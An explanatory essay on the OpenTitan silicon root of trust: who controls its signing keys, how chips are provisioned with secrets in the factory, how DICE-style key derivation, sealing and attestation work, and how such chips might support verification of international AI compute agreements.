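# OpenTitan: who owns the chip, who vouches for it, and how ownership changes hands

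## What OpenTitan is, and three views on who should control it

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a silicon root of trust, a small security chip or a block inside a larger chip that checks a machine's firmware before the machine runs it and gives other machines evidence of what is running. According to OpenTitan's own timeline, Google launched the project in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, and other partners. The public announcement followed in November 2019, and lowRISC still looks after the project. Anyone can read OpenTitan's design, but the earlier chips of this kind, which phones, laptops and servers had carried for years, were closed designs. *SYNFI* (2022), a paper on testing root-of-trust chips against deliberately induced faults, notes that a company that built a closed chip into a product had to trust the manufacturer.

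Publishing a chip's design does not determine who loads its secret keys, who signs its code or who can change that code later. OpenTitan divides these powers between the chip's maker and its owner. People disagree about whether either should have final authority.

### What a root of trust does

A computer starts by running a few instructions from permanent memory, which load a boot loader, which in turn loads the operating system. Malicious code in an early stage can hide from everything that runs later, so each stage should check the next one before running it. No earlier stage exists to check the first one, so everyone has to rely on it. This makes it the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every other security check depends on. In Google's servers, the company's Titan chips sit between the flash memory that holds the boot code and the processors that execute it. Google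 (2024) describes a boot process that keeps a machine out of the production fleet if any signature fails to verify.

The checks use several cryptographic tools. A *hash* function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash works as a fingerprint. Engineers call a hash of code or settings a *measurement*, which can identify a program but can't show whether the program is any good.

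A *key pair* is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key *sk* that the holder keeps secret and a public key *pk* that the holder publishes. To sign a message *m*, the holder computes a *signature*, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. A successful check shows which key produced the signature, but not whose key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement, from a party the verifier already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain company or device.

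*Attestation* combines these. The chip signs a statement containing measurements of its firmware, using a key that a certificate ties to genuine hardware. Whoever requests the statement normally sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can replay an old statement.

*Secure boot* allows the chip to run only code with a valid signature from the right key, whereas attestation does not block any code. Control over such a chip therefore has two parts, deciding what it runs and deciding what it reports to others, and someone can have one without the other.

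### Who signs what

OpenTitan's logical security model, the document that sets out what a compliant chip must do, names four parties. The Silicon Creator makes, packages and tests the chip and gives it its first identity. The Creator may be several companies: a design firm, a foundry, a packaging house and a firm that loads the keys. The Silicon Owner gives the chip a second identity and supplies its working software. Application Providers write programs that run on top of that software. The End User has no part in the identities or the boot stages.

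| Stage | Where it sits | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROM | Permanent memory in the silicon | Silicon Creator, who fixes it at manufacture | Starts the chip, checks the next stage, applies the most critical security settings |
| ROM_EXT | Flash | Silicon Creator signs it | Works around hardware faults, sets up the Creator Identity, helps assign an owner |
| BL0 and later boot loaders | Flash | Silicon Owner signs them | Continue the checks and lock away privileges that later code does not need |
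| Kernel | Flash | Silicon Owner signs it | Manages keys and storage, keeps applications apart |
| Applications | Flash | Application Provider | Whatever the product needs |

Execution runs one way, from the ROM to the kernel. Each stage locks the parts of the chip that later stages should not touch, and once it finishes, it cannot run again until the next reset. The Creator's code runs first, with the highest privilege. The Owner can inspect that code but cannot write a replacement for ROM_EXT that the chip will accept, because the Creator holds the signing key.

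In OpenTitan, an "owner" is whoever controls the signing key for a stage of software. Somebody who buys a Chromebook with an OpenTitan chip owns the laptop, but the Silicon Owner is whoever holds the keys for BL0, presumably Google. A customer who rents time on a server doesn't even own the hardware. A promise that OpenTitan puts owners in charge therefore applies to key holders, most of which are likely to be large companies.

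### Where the chips are

Earl Grey, a complete stand-alone chip, is the furthest along. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton produces it, and Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced on 4 March 2026 that Chromebooks containing it were on sale. This was later than planned, since Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) had promised the chip in Chromebooks shipping that year and in data centres "shortly after".

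It is less clear whether the chip is in Google's data centres yet. In March 2026 Google said that work was under way and that it expected deployment later in the year, but neither Google nor lowRISC appears to have announced the deployment since. The roadmap that lowRISC (2026) published in July describes Earl Grey as in mass production and mentions only Chromebooks. lowRISC's undated web page *OpenTitan* says the chips are in "several Google products and services", which may or may not include servers. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, a German research institute's account of laboratory attacks on the chip, says in one passage that the chip will be "soon in Google data centers" and in another that it is already in servers.

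Two other designs go inside larger chips. Darjeeling is a secure subsystem for big processors. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, and lowRISC lists Rivos's production server chips as using it. Peppermint is a smaller version for wearables and other low-power devices.

OpenTitan's circuits may also end up in Caliptra, a separate open-source root of trust that chipmakers build into data-centre processors. Caliptra's specification, from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, requires the processor to send measurements of its boot code and configuration to Caliptra, which stores them and reports them in signed attestations. Google uses Caliptra for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, its own AI processors. In its March 2026 post, Google added that engineers were adapting OpenTitan blocks for Caliptra. That could put parts of OpenTitan inside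 AI hardware, although reusing a circuit does not carry over OpenTitan's ownership rules.

Outsiders can study the logic of OpenTitan's design, but the open design does not cover everything in a finished chip. lowRISC warns that a real chip also needs analogue circuits, such as the source of random numbers, and memories from the foundry, and that these are proprietary and usually closed. The Nuvoton and Rivos chips are also not on open sale.

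### The case for the owner

Google makes a practical argument for ownership transfer, the procedure that hands a chip from one Silicon Owner to the next. It says the procedure helps customers move away from "co-signing" and leaves them in full control of their own update schedule. Co-signing usually means that the chip's vendor must add its signature to the customer's firmware before the chip will run it. If a cloud company finds a security hole in its boot code under that arrangement, every server stays exposed until the vendor signs the fix, which will never happen if the vendor has gone bankrupt. An owner with its own keys can ship the fix without waiting for the vendor.

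An older view is more demanding. In 2003 Microsoft and an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, were planning to put security chips into ordinary PCs. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found most of the plans useful but objected to remote attestation. Some online banks at the time said they required Microsoft's browser, but people could use a different one by setting it to identify itself as Microsoft's. Schoen argued in *Trusted Computing* (2003) that attestation would defeat this trick. The chip would then protect the computer against its owner as well as it did against viruses, and any company with market power could dictate what software its customers ran.

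Defenders of the plans replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this naive because, once enough services demand an attestation, people who decline to give one have to do without those services. A year later, EFF (2004) similarly warned the consortium that its chips would alter the balance of power within the PC and threaten competition.

Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override". An owner who was physically present could have the chip sign any description of the machine's software she chose, even a false one. A virus could not do this, so a bank would still find out about changes made without the customer's knowledge, but no longer about those the customer had made on purpose.

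A blog post from the same week, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), called the override self-defeating, like repairing certificates by letting anyone forge them. It also argued that the worst lock-in would come from sealed storage, which encrypts data so that only one program can open it. Schoen wanted to keep that feature. The forgery comparison is right when the outsider distrusts the owner, but not when the two are on the same side, as when a bank wants to know whether criminals have taken over a customer's computer. Schoen acknowledged that with the override, nobody could send work to a stranger's machine and rely on the result, and online games could not use attestation to shut out cheaters. He thought this was an acceptable trade-off for home computers.

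OpenTitan gives its owners what Google describes, but not what Schoen wanted. The Owner chooses the code and can change it, but is not meant to be able to hide the change. OpenTitan's model ties the Owner Identity to a particular combination of hardware and owner software, and has no provision for attesting to a different one.

### The case for the maker

The same model also allows for ownership that never changes. One company makes the chip, gives it an identity and writes its software, and nobody downstream can alter any of it. OpenTitan compares this to the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, the type of security chip that Schoen was writing about. Such a chip has one identity instead of separate ones for Creator and Owner. SIM cards are a variation in which the company that provisions the card performs the last step of manufacture and also acts as its owner. Because creator and owner trust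 each other, a second identity would add nothing. lowRISC notes that Earl Grey can implement the full TPM specification, so fixed and transferable control don't require different silicon.

OpenTitan describes the arrangement without arguing for it, but there is a good case for it. An outside verifier only has to check one company's certificates and recognise a short list of firmware versions. If a thousand owners write their own firmware, the verifier needs a thousand lists, many from unfamiliar organisations. Security certification is slow and needs specialist laboratories, but a maker with fixed firmware can do it once and spread the cost over every chip it sells. A transfer procedure can also be attacked, and a chip that cannot change hands avoids that risk. Most people with a SIM card or a cheap laptop will never want to write boot code, so they would not have used the control they give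 up.

These buyers depend on the maker, so a bug stays until the maker fixes it. A maker that turned dishonest, or received a secret order from its government, could sign firmware that attests falsely, and the buyer would have no independent key with which to challenge it. Schoen, crediting Ruediger Weiss, raised the related problem that the owner of a cryptographic chip cannot easily tell whether it follows its published specification, and that a malicious chip could leak secrets through the certificates it issues. Publishing the design makes honest mistakes easier to find, but it does not show that the chip in a particular machine matches that design.

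### The case for neither

A different group, concerned with rules on AI, wants chips that an outsider can trust even when the maker and the holder both want to deceive him. Developing the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised processors, so states that agreed to limits could in principle verify compliance by checking the processors. But no government wants a rival's inspectors reading its models and code, and it is hard to name an inspector whom all the major powers would trust.

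*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to do the inspector's job. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that would monitor data going in and out and sign claims such as "this model was trained with less than *X* operations", without disclosing anything else. Breaking into the enclosure would wipe the signing key and, if the parties wished, permanently disable the AI chip. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), stated most bluntly that the aim is for every player to be highly confident that no player has the technical means to break the rules alone.

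In this scheme, the power to set the rules can rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, require the device to accept an update if and only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance have authorised it. To verify past behaviour, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough, since large-scale cheating would be discovered. To back a promise about future behaviour, the enclosure must disable the chip when someone tampers with it, because a state that had decided to break a treaty openly would not care about leaving traces.

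Not all proposals for governing AI through hardware spread control in this way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. Whoever issues the licences has a veto over a machine that somebody else paid for. That is much closer to maker control, possibly with a government backing the maker, and Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling for political reasons. The problem with the guarantee processor is that, by Ansari's classification, it still requires research and development. Ansari also cites an estimate from Onni Aarne and co-authors at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that metering computation on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to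 develop and another four years to deploy widely.

OpenTitan appears by name in this literature, but the connection is weak. Ansari reports that the guarantee-processor proposal recommends using OpenTitan or Caliptra. In their own technical report, Petrie and Aarne are more reserved, citing OpenTitan, Caliptra and a third open design, TROPIC01, as alternatives among existing processors that could satisfy "at least a minimal version" of their requirements. Ideally, they want a processor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell AI chip, which is far beyond any small security chip. OpenTitan would more plausibly hold the keys and check the updates while something faster monitored the workload. That division of work is an inference, as is the idea that a group of states could jointly hold the Silicon Owner's keys.

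A separate, small, open chip is still appealing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), companies that design AI chips and other fast processors mostly seem not to follow important security practices, such as having outside experts attack the chips. Outside experts have at least attacked Earl Grey, in Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory.

This conflicts with Schoen's view that "treating computer owners as adversaries is not progress in computer security", since the guarantee processor is designed to treat them that way. But Schoen had in mind a person at home facing Microsoft, while Petrie and Aarne have in mind a state or a company with thousands of AI chips facing its rivals. It is consistent to want an override for the person at home and refuse it to the state or company, though this is difficult to do if one chip design serves both.

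### Where the views part

Maker control and owner control both require trust in the factory. Even under owner control, a new owner first checks that a chip is genuine using a certificate tied to the Creator Identity. If the factory certified a fake, the owner's keys would not help. The problem is worse between rival states. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* left the security of the assembly chain out of scope, and a year later Petrie and colleagues wanted the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or fitting three processors from different manufacturers and taking the majority result. They also warn that a state that helps with the design could plant a weakness that would be very hard to find.

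Schoen wanted the owner to decide what an outsider can learn from the chip. Under a treaty, the outsider needs to learn that a rule was kept, and preferably nothing more. An OpenTitan attestation covers the chip's own hardware, firmware and owner, but it does not show what an AI processor on the same board has been computing.

Google's case depends on an owner being able to act without the maker. Yet in OpenTitan's model the maker, called the Creator, signs ROM_EXT, which runs before any of the owner's code, and also endorses the record that carries a new owner's keys. If every transfer needs that endorsement, the maker still has a say over who may own the chip, even though it has given up its say over firmware updates.

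## How a chip gets its secret keys in the factory, and whether they stay secret

A newly made OpenTitan chip has no secrets and no identity. It gets both in the factory, where several companies handle it. The Silicon Creator has to organise the work so that as few of these companies as possible can see the secrets. Anyone who copied the secrets could later impersonate the chip, and an outside verifier would probably not notice.

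### From wafer to shipment

A foundry makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and the chips go through their first test before they are cut apart. A packaging house then seals each chip in a case and tests it again. OpenTitan's specification for this process, *Device Provisioning*, describes each stage.

At the wafer test the chip starts in a raw state, in which it can do almost nothing except accept an unlock token, a secret number that authorises a change of state. The tester, an automatic machine that connects to the chip's pins, sends the token and the chip enters a test state. The tester then calibrates the analogue circuits and writes a device identifier into the chip's one-time programmable (OTP) memory. Later stages use this identifier, like a serial number, to look up the chip's tokens and certificate. The tester also writes two more tokens, one for reopening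 a locked chip and one for ending the tests, and can then lock the chip for transport. A locked chip runs no code and allows no debugging, so a stolen wafer is of little use without the tokens.

At the packaging house, another tester reopens the chip, repeats the tests and sends the exit token, which moves the chip into its production state. The chip can't go back to testing after that. Personalization then gives the chip its secrets and a certificate for its Creator Identity. Next, the tester loads the factory image, which contains at least ROM_EXT, and checks the Creator Identity against the certificate. A copy of the certificate goes to a device registry, where future owners can find it. The chip has no owner at this point, although the Creator may offer to install the first one before shipping.

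### Who can reopen a finished chip

OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* sets out which functions the hardware enables in each state. The chip records its state in one-time programmable (OTP) memory, so no change can be undone.

| State | Runs code | Debug access | Where the chip can go next, apart from scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | No | Testing, with a token that is the same for all chips |
| Test, unlocked | Yes | Yes | Locked or repair without a token; development or production with one |
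| Test, locked | No | No | Back to testing or on to production, with a token |
| Development (DEV) | Yes | Yes | Repair, with a token unique to the chip |
| Production (PROD) | Yes | No | Repair, with a token unique to the chip |
| Production, final (PROD_END) | Yes | No | Nowhere |
| Repair (RMA) | Yes | Yes | Nowhere |
| Scrap | No | No | Nowhere |

The hardware can't store the root secrets while a chip is raw or in a test state. OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* therefore divides the writing of OTP memory into three rounds, with the unlock tokens first, the chip's settings second and the root secrets last. Whoever runs the early tests has full debug access, but the chip doesn't yet contain anything worth stealing.

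A chip that fails in use may have to go back to the Creator, who needs debug access again to diagnose it and controls the token that grants this access. To prevent the Creator from opening a working chip and reading the owner's keys, the hardware erases everything the owner has stored in flash, including the owner's code, and confirms the erasure before the chip enters the repair state. The life-cycle state is also one of the inputs to the key manager, the block that derives the chip's keys, so a chip in the repair state derives different keys from those it had in production. According to OpenTitan, nobody can ever recreate the old keys. Anything the owner encrypted with them stays unreadable, and the Creator can't use the opened chip to pose as the owner.

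An owner who wants to rule out repair access can ask for chips in the final production state, but then nobody can fully debug a faulty one. Moving a chip to the scrap state requires no token or consent from the owner, so anyone able to send the right command can permanently disable the chip, though not read it. The OpenTitan project also decided against temporary debug access for production chips, because an outsider could use it to take over a chip without the chip's processor detecting it.

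### Two ways to make the secrets

Personalization also involves the provisioning appliance, a server on the factory floor with a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs with them. The appliance signs the chip's certificate on the Creator's behalf. Either the appliance or the chip can generate the chip's secrets.

In the method that OpenTitan calls injection, the appliance makes them:

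1. The tester loads personalization software, and the chip checks the signature on it.
2. The chip generates a temporary key pair and sends out the public key *pk*, its device identifier *id* and a tag *t* = MAC(*K*, *pk* ‖ *id*). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a checksum that only a holder of the secret key *K* can compute. The chip and the appliance share *K*.
3. The appliance computes the tag for itself. If the two differ, the tester aborts.
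4. The appliance generates the device secrets and the certificate, encrypts them with a key derived from *pk*, and sends them through the tester.
5. The chip checks the sender's key against a list in the personalization software, decrypts the package and stores the secrets in OTP memory and flash.

In self-generation, the chip draws the secrets from its own source of random numbers and stores them. It exports only the public key of its Creator Identity and a tag computed from *K* as before. The appliance checks the tag, signs a certificate for that public key and sends the certificate back.

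The tester can't read the secrets under either method, because it relays only encrypted data or public keys. But under injection, the appliance holds every chip's secrets in readable form, at least briefly. Someone who controlled its software could keep copies, and no later examination of the chips would reveal the copying. Self-generation avoids this risk because the only copy of a chip's secrets is inside the chip.

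Self-generation depends more on the chip's random numbers than injection does. If those numbers were predictable, someone who knew the flaw could work out the secrets without touching the chip, and outsiders usually can't inspect the noise source. A Creator might prefer injection because it trusts the HSM's random numbers more. The personalization software is another weak point because it runs on the chip while the chip is making its secrets, so whoever signs that software could sign a version that leaks them.

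### Whom the factory process trusts

OpenTitan does not trust the foundry or the packaging house to keep secrets. On the factory floor, it trusts only the chip and the appliance. Because the building's operator is not trusted, the appliance verifies its own software when it starts, and a cloud service authenticates the appliance before sending its signing keys in encrypted form. In effect, OpenTitan trusts whoever runs that service and writes the appliance's software, normally the Creator or a contractor.

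The specification also assumes that the foundry and the packaging house do not collude against the step that authenticates the chip, though it mentions some mitigations the designers have considered. It probably needs this assumption because of the shared key *K*. Somebody has to put a secret into the chip before the chip has any other secrets to protect it. In the project's current factory software, this is a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret", which the tester writes into an isolated part of flash during the wafer test. OpenTitan's *manuf testplan* requires engineers to confirm that nobody can read such a value back at that stage, and that it is present once the chip has moved to production.

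The packaging house therefore shouldn't learn the value. The wafer test equipment presumably handles the value unencrypted, since the blank chip couldn't decrypt anything. A dishonest wafer tester could keep a copy but would have no access to the appliance that signs certificates. If the tester gave the copy to someone at the packaging house, the two could get a genuine certificate for a fake chip.

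The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary commerce, because the two plants often belong to different companies and both would lose customers if they were caught. It is weaker if one company does both jobs or one government can give orders to both plants, which is what a rival state would worry about. A foundry could also act alone by altering the circuit, and then it would matter little who had generated the secrets.

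A chip that generates its own secrets keeps them from the appliance, but the appliance can still sign a certificate for any key. Without help from either plant, its operator could make a key pair on a laptop and sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to an OpenTitan chip. A verifier who checked the signature would find it valid.

### The factory software, and what Rivos has announced

Most of this process is now public code, in the open-source repository opentitan-provisioning (OpenTitan, 2024). *Provisioning System*, a page on the repository's wiki (OpenTitan, June 2025), is more specific than the specification on several points. It describes only self-generation, and it describes the chip signing its certificate data with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret, whereas the specification left the authentication method open.

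According to the wiki, the appliance also creates a different repair token for each chip and stores only a hash of it on the chip. It encrypts the token with a public key whose private half is in an offline HSM, and it keeps no copy, so stealing the appliance would not let someone unlock chips already shipped. The connection between the tester and the appliance has looser requirements, since the wiki lists certificates for authenticating the two machines to each other as optional, alongside access tokens for each product.

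OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c*, the program that runs on the chip during personalization, matches this account. It waits for the hash of the repair token, creates the root secrets on the chip, sends out certificates and receives the signed ones. In the standard format, the appliance signs only the certificate for the Creator Identity, and the chip signs the two for the layers above. Before it finishes, the program checks that the settings it described in the certificate match those in OTP memory and then locks them. According to pkg.go.dev (2025), an index of public code, the repository also has a call for registering each device and a separate job that copies the records to a remote registry. This fits the specification's requirement that the factory be able to keep working when its network connection fails.

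Public code makes the process easier to audit, but doesn't prove which version a factory ran. The personalization program logs a hash of itself when it starts, and an auditor could compare that with the hash of a build of the published source. But because the program reports its own hash, a malicious version could print the hash of the published version instead.

Much less is public about how Rivos provisioned its Darjeeling-based root of trust. OpenTitan lists an October 2025 post in whose title Rivos announced "Secure Provisioning of Integrated OpenTitan Root of Trust During SoC Production". The SoC, or system on chip, is the larger processor that contains the root of trust. OpenTitan also describes the provisioning as successful in its timeline. Neither the listing nor the timeline includes the method Rivos used or the companies it trusted, so the announcement is evidence that provisioning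 inside a large processor works, but little evidence about who could have seen the secrets. An integrated root of trust may be harder to protect in the factory because it has to go through the same tests as the rest of the processor.

### The keys that check the first software

The chip needs a key before it can check the personalization software. *Device Provisioning* describes storing these secure-boot root keys in the ROM, where they would be the same in every chip of a production run and changing them would require new silicon. Earl Grey, the stand-alone chip, no longer keeps them there. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the factory now writes them into OTP memory while the chip is in a test state, as it does for Darjeeling.

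Each chip has four slots for ECDSA keys, a conventional type, and four for SLH-DSA keys, a newer type meant to withstand quantum computers. The first slot of each type is for testing and repair, and the other three are for normal use. An ECDSA key takes 68 bytes and an SLH-DSA key takes 40, so the eight slots and a 32-byte hash of the whole set take up 464 bytes. The ROM checks that hash before it uses any of the keys.

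The factory locks this area, and afterwards nobody can add a key. A second area stays writable and records whether each slot is blank, in use or revoked, so that the chip can stop accepting a compromised key after it has shipped. ROM_EXT has to prevent the owner's software from writing to this second area, or malicious code could revoke the keys and disable the chip.

The keys for normal use belong to whoever controls that version of the product. According to OpenTitan, this may be a Silicon Owner, which then acts as an "effective" Silicon Creator. Such an owner can sign its own ROM_EXT, the boot stage that other owners have to accept from the Creator. This provides much of the independence that Google promises, but probably only to companies large enough to order their own production run. Anyone who acquires a chip later gets the root keys that the factory wrote.

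Storing keys in OTP memory requires trusting the packaging house, whose tester writes them, whereas keys in the ROM come from the foundry with the rest of the silicon. A dishonest operator could in principle use the tester to write their own key, and the chip would then accept personalization software from the wrong party. The chip's certificate includes a hash of the root keys, which should expose an accidental mix-up. A deliberate swap would be harder to catch, because the personalization software computes that hash.

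### What the laboratory tested

A chip's secrets can still leak after it leaves the factory if someone with time and good equipment gets hold of it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* assumed such an attacker, with physical access and "very strong attacker capabilities". The team used two main kinds of attack. *Side-channel analysis* measures physical traces of a computation, such as power use, to infer the key. *Fault injection* disturbs the chip, here with lasers or electromagnetic pulses, to try to make it skip a check or make an error that reveals secret information.

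The targets included the main processor core, the memory, the accelerator for public-key arithmetic and the other cryptographic circuits. Staff exposed the silicon with chemicals and precision milling, then used the faint light that working circuits emit to find the parts worth attacking. The laboratory's site is certified at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but being tested there does not certify Earl Grey.

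In a 2026 press release, Fraunhofer AISEC said it had worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton on engineering samples and production chips. The work led to "several hardening measures" and better test tools for future versions and deployments of the chip. Existing chips can't receive circuit changes, so the Chromebooks now on sale may benefit only from software fixes.

Neither of the institute's two accounts lists the weaknesses it found or how much effort an extraction took. The test framework, a catalogue of attacks with the tools to run them, is public. Another laboratory could therefore repeat the experiments, although it might have to take a chip out of a Chromebook. Repeating them would be worthwhile because Fraunhofer AISEC used test firmware from lowRISC and has since joined the project as an official testing partner. Help from the designers usually makes such tests more thorough,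 but it also makes the tester less independent. The evaluation covered finished chips, so it offers little evidence about the appliance or the people who run it.

### How much of the maker everyone has to trust

If a chip generates its own secrets, the maker doesn't have to know them, and the maker's power to reopen a chip for repair does not give it the owner's keys. The claim that everyone must trust the maker is therefore too broad if it means that the maker necessarily knows every chip's secrets. A large owner can also take over the signing of ROM_EXT.

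The claim holds for authenticity. Someone has to certify that a given public key belongs to a real chip, and in the published process a single appliance does this with the Creator's authority. A company buying chips for its own servers can accept this, since its supplier has a reputation to lose and might agree to an audit. Rival states would have reason to ask for more, such as having several parties sign each certificate so that no single party could certify a fake. They would still have to verify that the foundry had built the circuit they agreed on, because signatures can't establish that.

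## How the chip proves what it is and who owns it

An OpenTitan chip leaves the factory with root secrets and a certificate for its Creator Identity. That certificate can't cover the owner's code, which the owner may write years later and change every month. The chip therefore derives further keys at every boot that depend on the code it is about to run.

### Turning code into keys

The method comes from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. A DICE chip starts with a secret that no other chip has. Before one boot stage hands over to the next, it hashes the next stage and mixes the hash into its own secret:

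*secret*ₙ₊₁ = KDF(*secret*ₙ, *measurement*ₙ₊₁)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that makes a new secret from an old one and other data. The current stage passes the new secret to the next stage and destroys or locks the old one. The next stage can't compute the old secret from the new one, and if someone changes even one bit of that stage, it gets an unrelated secret.

Each secret also yields a key pair, and each stage uses its private key to sign a certificate for the next stage's public key. Google's Pigweed software project has a detailed version of the scheme, *Open Profile for DICE*, that strictly separates the stages. It does not allow a stage even to offer the next one a service that uses the earlier stage's secret.

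In OpenTitan, the key manager does the derivations in hardware. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes each step as irreversible until the next power cycle. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives three steps, in which KM is the key manager's one-way function and "|" joins inputs end to end:

- CreatorRootKey = KM(RootKey, HardwareRevisionSecret | RomHash | HealthState | DeviceIdentifier | Binding₁)
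- OwnerIntermediateKey = KM(CreatorRootKey, CreatorSeed | Binding₂)
- OwnerKey = KM(OwnerIntermediateKey, OwnerSeed | Binding₃)

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| RootKey | Random secret from personalization, in OTP memory |
| HardwareRevisionSecret | Constant built into the circuit, not unique to one chip |
| RomHash | Hash of the ROM, which hardware computes |
| HealthState | Measurement of the life-cycle state and debug mode |
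| DeviceIdentifier | The chip's 256-bit public serial number |
| Binding₁ | Hash of the settings in OTP memory |
| CreatorSeed | A second factory secret, in flash |
| Binding₂ | Hash of ROM_EXT |
| OwnerSeed | Secret that the chip gets when it changes owner, in flash |
| Binding₃ | Hash combining the measurements of BL0 and the owner configuration |

The chip then turns each of the three results into a key pair. According to OpenTitan's *otbn_boot_services.h*, the private key is *d* = (*a* XOR *k*) mod *n*, where *k* comes from the key manager, *a* is a separate seed that the factory wrote to flash, and *n* is a public constant of the P-256 elliptic curve. The public key is *d*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. An attacker who extracted only *a* or only *k* couldn't compute *d*.

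CreatorRootKey produces the Creator Identity, which DICE calls the UDS (unique device secret). OwnerIntermediateKey produces the compound device identifier CDI_0, and OwnerKey produces CDI_1, the Owner Identity layer.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes an older two-key scheme, in which the Creator Identity covers both the ROM and ROM_EXT and signs the Owner Identity directly. The document confusingly labels the Owner Identity CDI0. In the current scheme, an extra layer normally lets the Creator update ROM_EXT without affecting the factory certificate.

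### Which changes give the chip a new identity

A change at one layer changes the keys at that layer and every later one:

| Change | UDS | CDI_0 | CDI_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New OTP setting | New | New | New |
| New ROM_EXT | Same | New | New |
| New owner firmware (BL0) | Same | Same | New |
| New owner | Same | Documents disagree | New |

A new OTP setting is the most disruptive because the factory certificate still contains the old UDS key. Under OpenTitan's *dice_chain.c*, the program that builds the certificates, the chip then prints an error and boots normally, but its later attestations fail. This should be rare, since the factory locks most settings. Revoking one of the Creator's signing keys after shipment might be an exception. The UDS certificate includes a hash of the memory area that records revocations, so that hash would at least be out of date. If the first binding value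 also covers this area, the UDS key would change too.

The disagreement in the last row is about which step uses the owner's secret. *Identities and Root Keys* puts it in the third step, so a new owner would change only CDI_1. *Theory of Operation*, which describes the hardware, puts it in the second, so a new owner would change CDI_0 as well. The hardware description is probably more reliable, because its list of error checks also shows the key manager checking the owner's secret in the second step. Either way, the UDS stays the same and a verifier can recognise the chip after a sale, though a verifier that had stored the CDI_0 key as a permanent identifier might not.

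### Keeping stored data readable

Keys that change with every update are good for attestation but bad for encrypting stored data. If the owner encrypted a disk password with a key derived from BL0's hash, the next bug fix to BL0 would change the key and make the password unreadable.

The key manager therefore runs a second chain for *sealing* data so that only the same chip in an acceptable state can open it. Both chains use the same hardware inputs and seeds. They differ only in their binding values, which are hashes in the attestation chain and, in the sealing chain, labels that stay the same across approved updates. The first label comes from ROM_EXT's signed manifest, the header that describes the image, and ROM_EXT determines the second. The third combines a value chosen by the owner with the type of key that signed BL0 (production, development or test), so firmware signed with a development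 key can't open production data.

This alone would let an attacker reinstall an old, vulnerable version of BL0 and read everything. To prevent this, ROM_EXT reads the maximum key version from BL0's signed manifest and sets it in the key manager, which then won't derive keys with a higher version. Firmware can therefore read data sealed under its maximum key version or an earlier one, but not a later one.

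Sealing depends on secure boot, as Pigweed notes, because the keys no longer depend on the exact code. Any BL0 that the owner signs with a production key and the same label can open the data. This protects the owner against thieves, but it doesn't protect a user of the machine against the owner's next update. The lock-in that critics of sealed storage feared in 2003 is possible here too, though the Silicon Owner would control it.

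In OpenTitan's *rom_ext.c*, the chip derives valid sealing keys only while its ownership is settled, a state called LockedOwner. In any other state, such as during a transfer, ROM_EXT substitutes a meaningless label, so firmware can't open the owner's data.

### What a verifier checks

To find out what a server's OpenTitan chip is running, a bank, for example, needs the Creator's public key and lists of the hashes the bank accepts.

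1. The bank sends a fresh random number. The owner's software signs it with an attestation key and returns the signature and the certificates.
2. The bank checks the UDS certificate with the Creator's public key. According to OpenTitan's *dice.c*, this certificate contains hashes of the OTP settings and of the Creator's code-signing keys, and a flag for open debug access.
3. With the UDS public key, the bank checks the CDI_0 certificate, which contains ROM_EXT's hash and security version.
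4. With the CDI_0 public key, it checks the CDI_1 certificate. This contains the hashes of BL0 and the owner configuration, BL0's security version, and a flag that is set if BL0's signature came from a non-production key.
5. With the CDI_1 public key, it checks the certificate for the attestation key, and with that key the signature on its random number.

The attestation key is separate because Open DICE reserves the UDS and CDI keys for signing certificates. OpenTitan leaves the format of its certificate to the owner.

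The bank can check the signatures easily, but it also has to know which ROM_EXT releases are sound, what the BL0 with a given hash does, and whose configuration has a given hash.

A DICE chip has no reliable clock when it makes a certificate, so it sets the expiry date to the last second of the year 9999. The certificate for a version of BL0 with a known vulnerability will therefore keep verifying indefinitely. The bank also has to set its own minimum security versions and reject anything older.

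### Who vouches for the first certificate

So far the Creator has acted as a certificate authority (CA), whose signature anyone can check offline with one public key. OpenTitan also lets the chip sign its own UDS certificate. Anyone can sign their own certificate, so a self-signed one proves nothing until the verifier finds it in a device registry. Only authenticated parties may add entries to the registry, and owners must be able to check its identity and connect to it securely.

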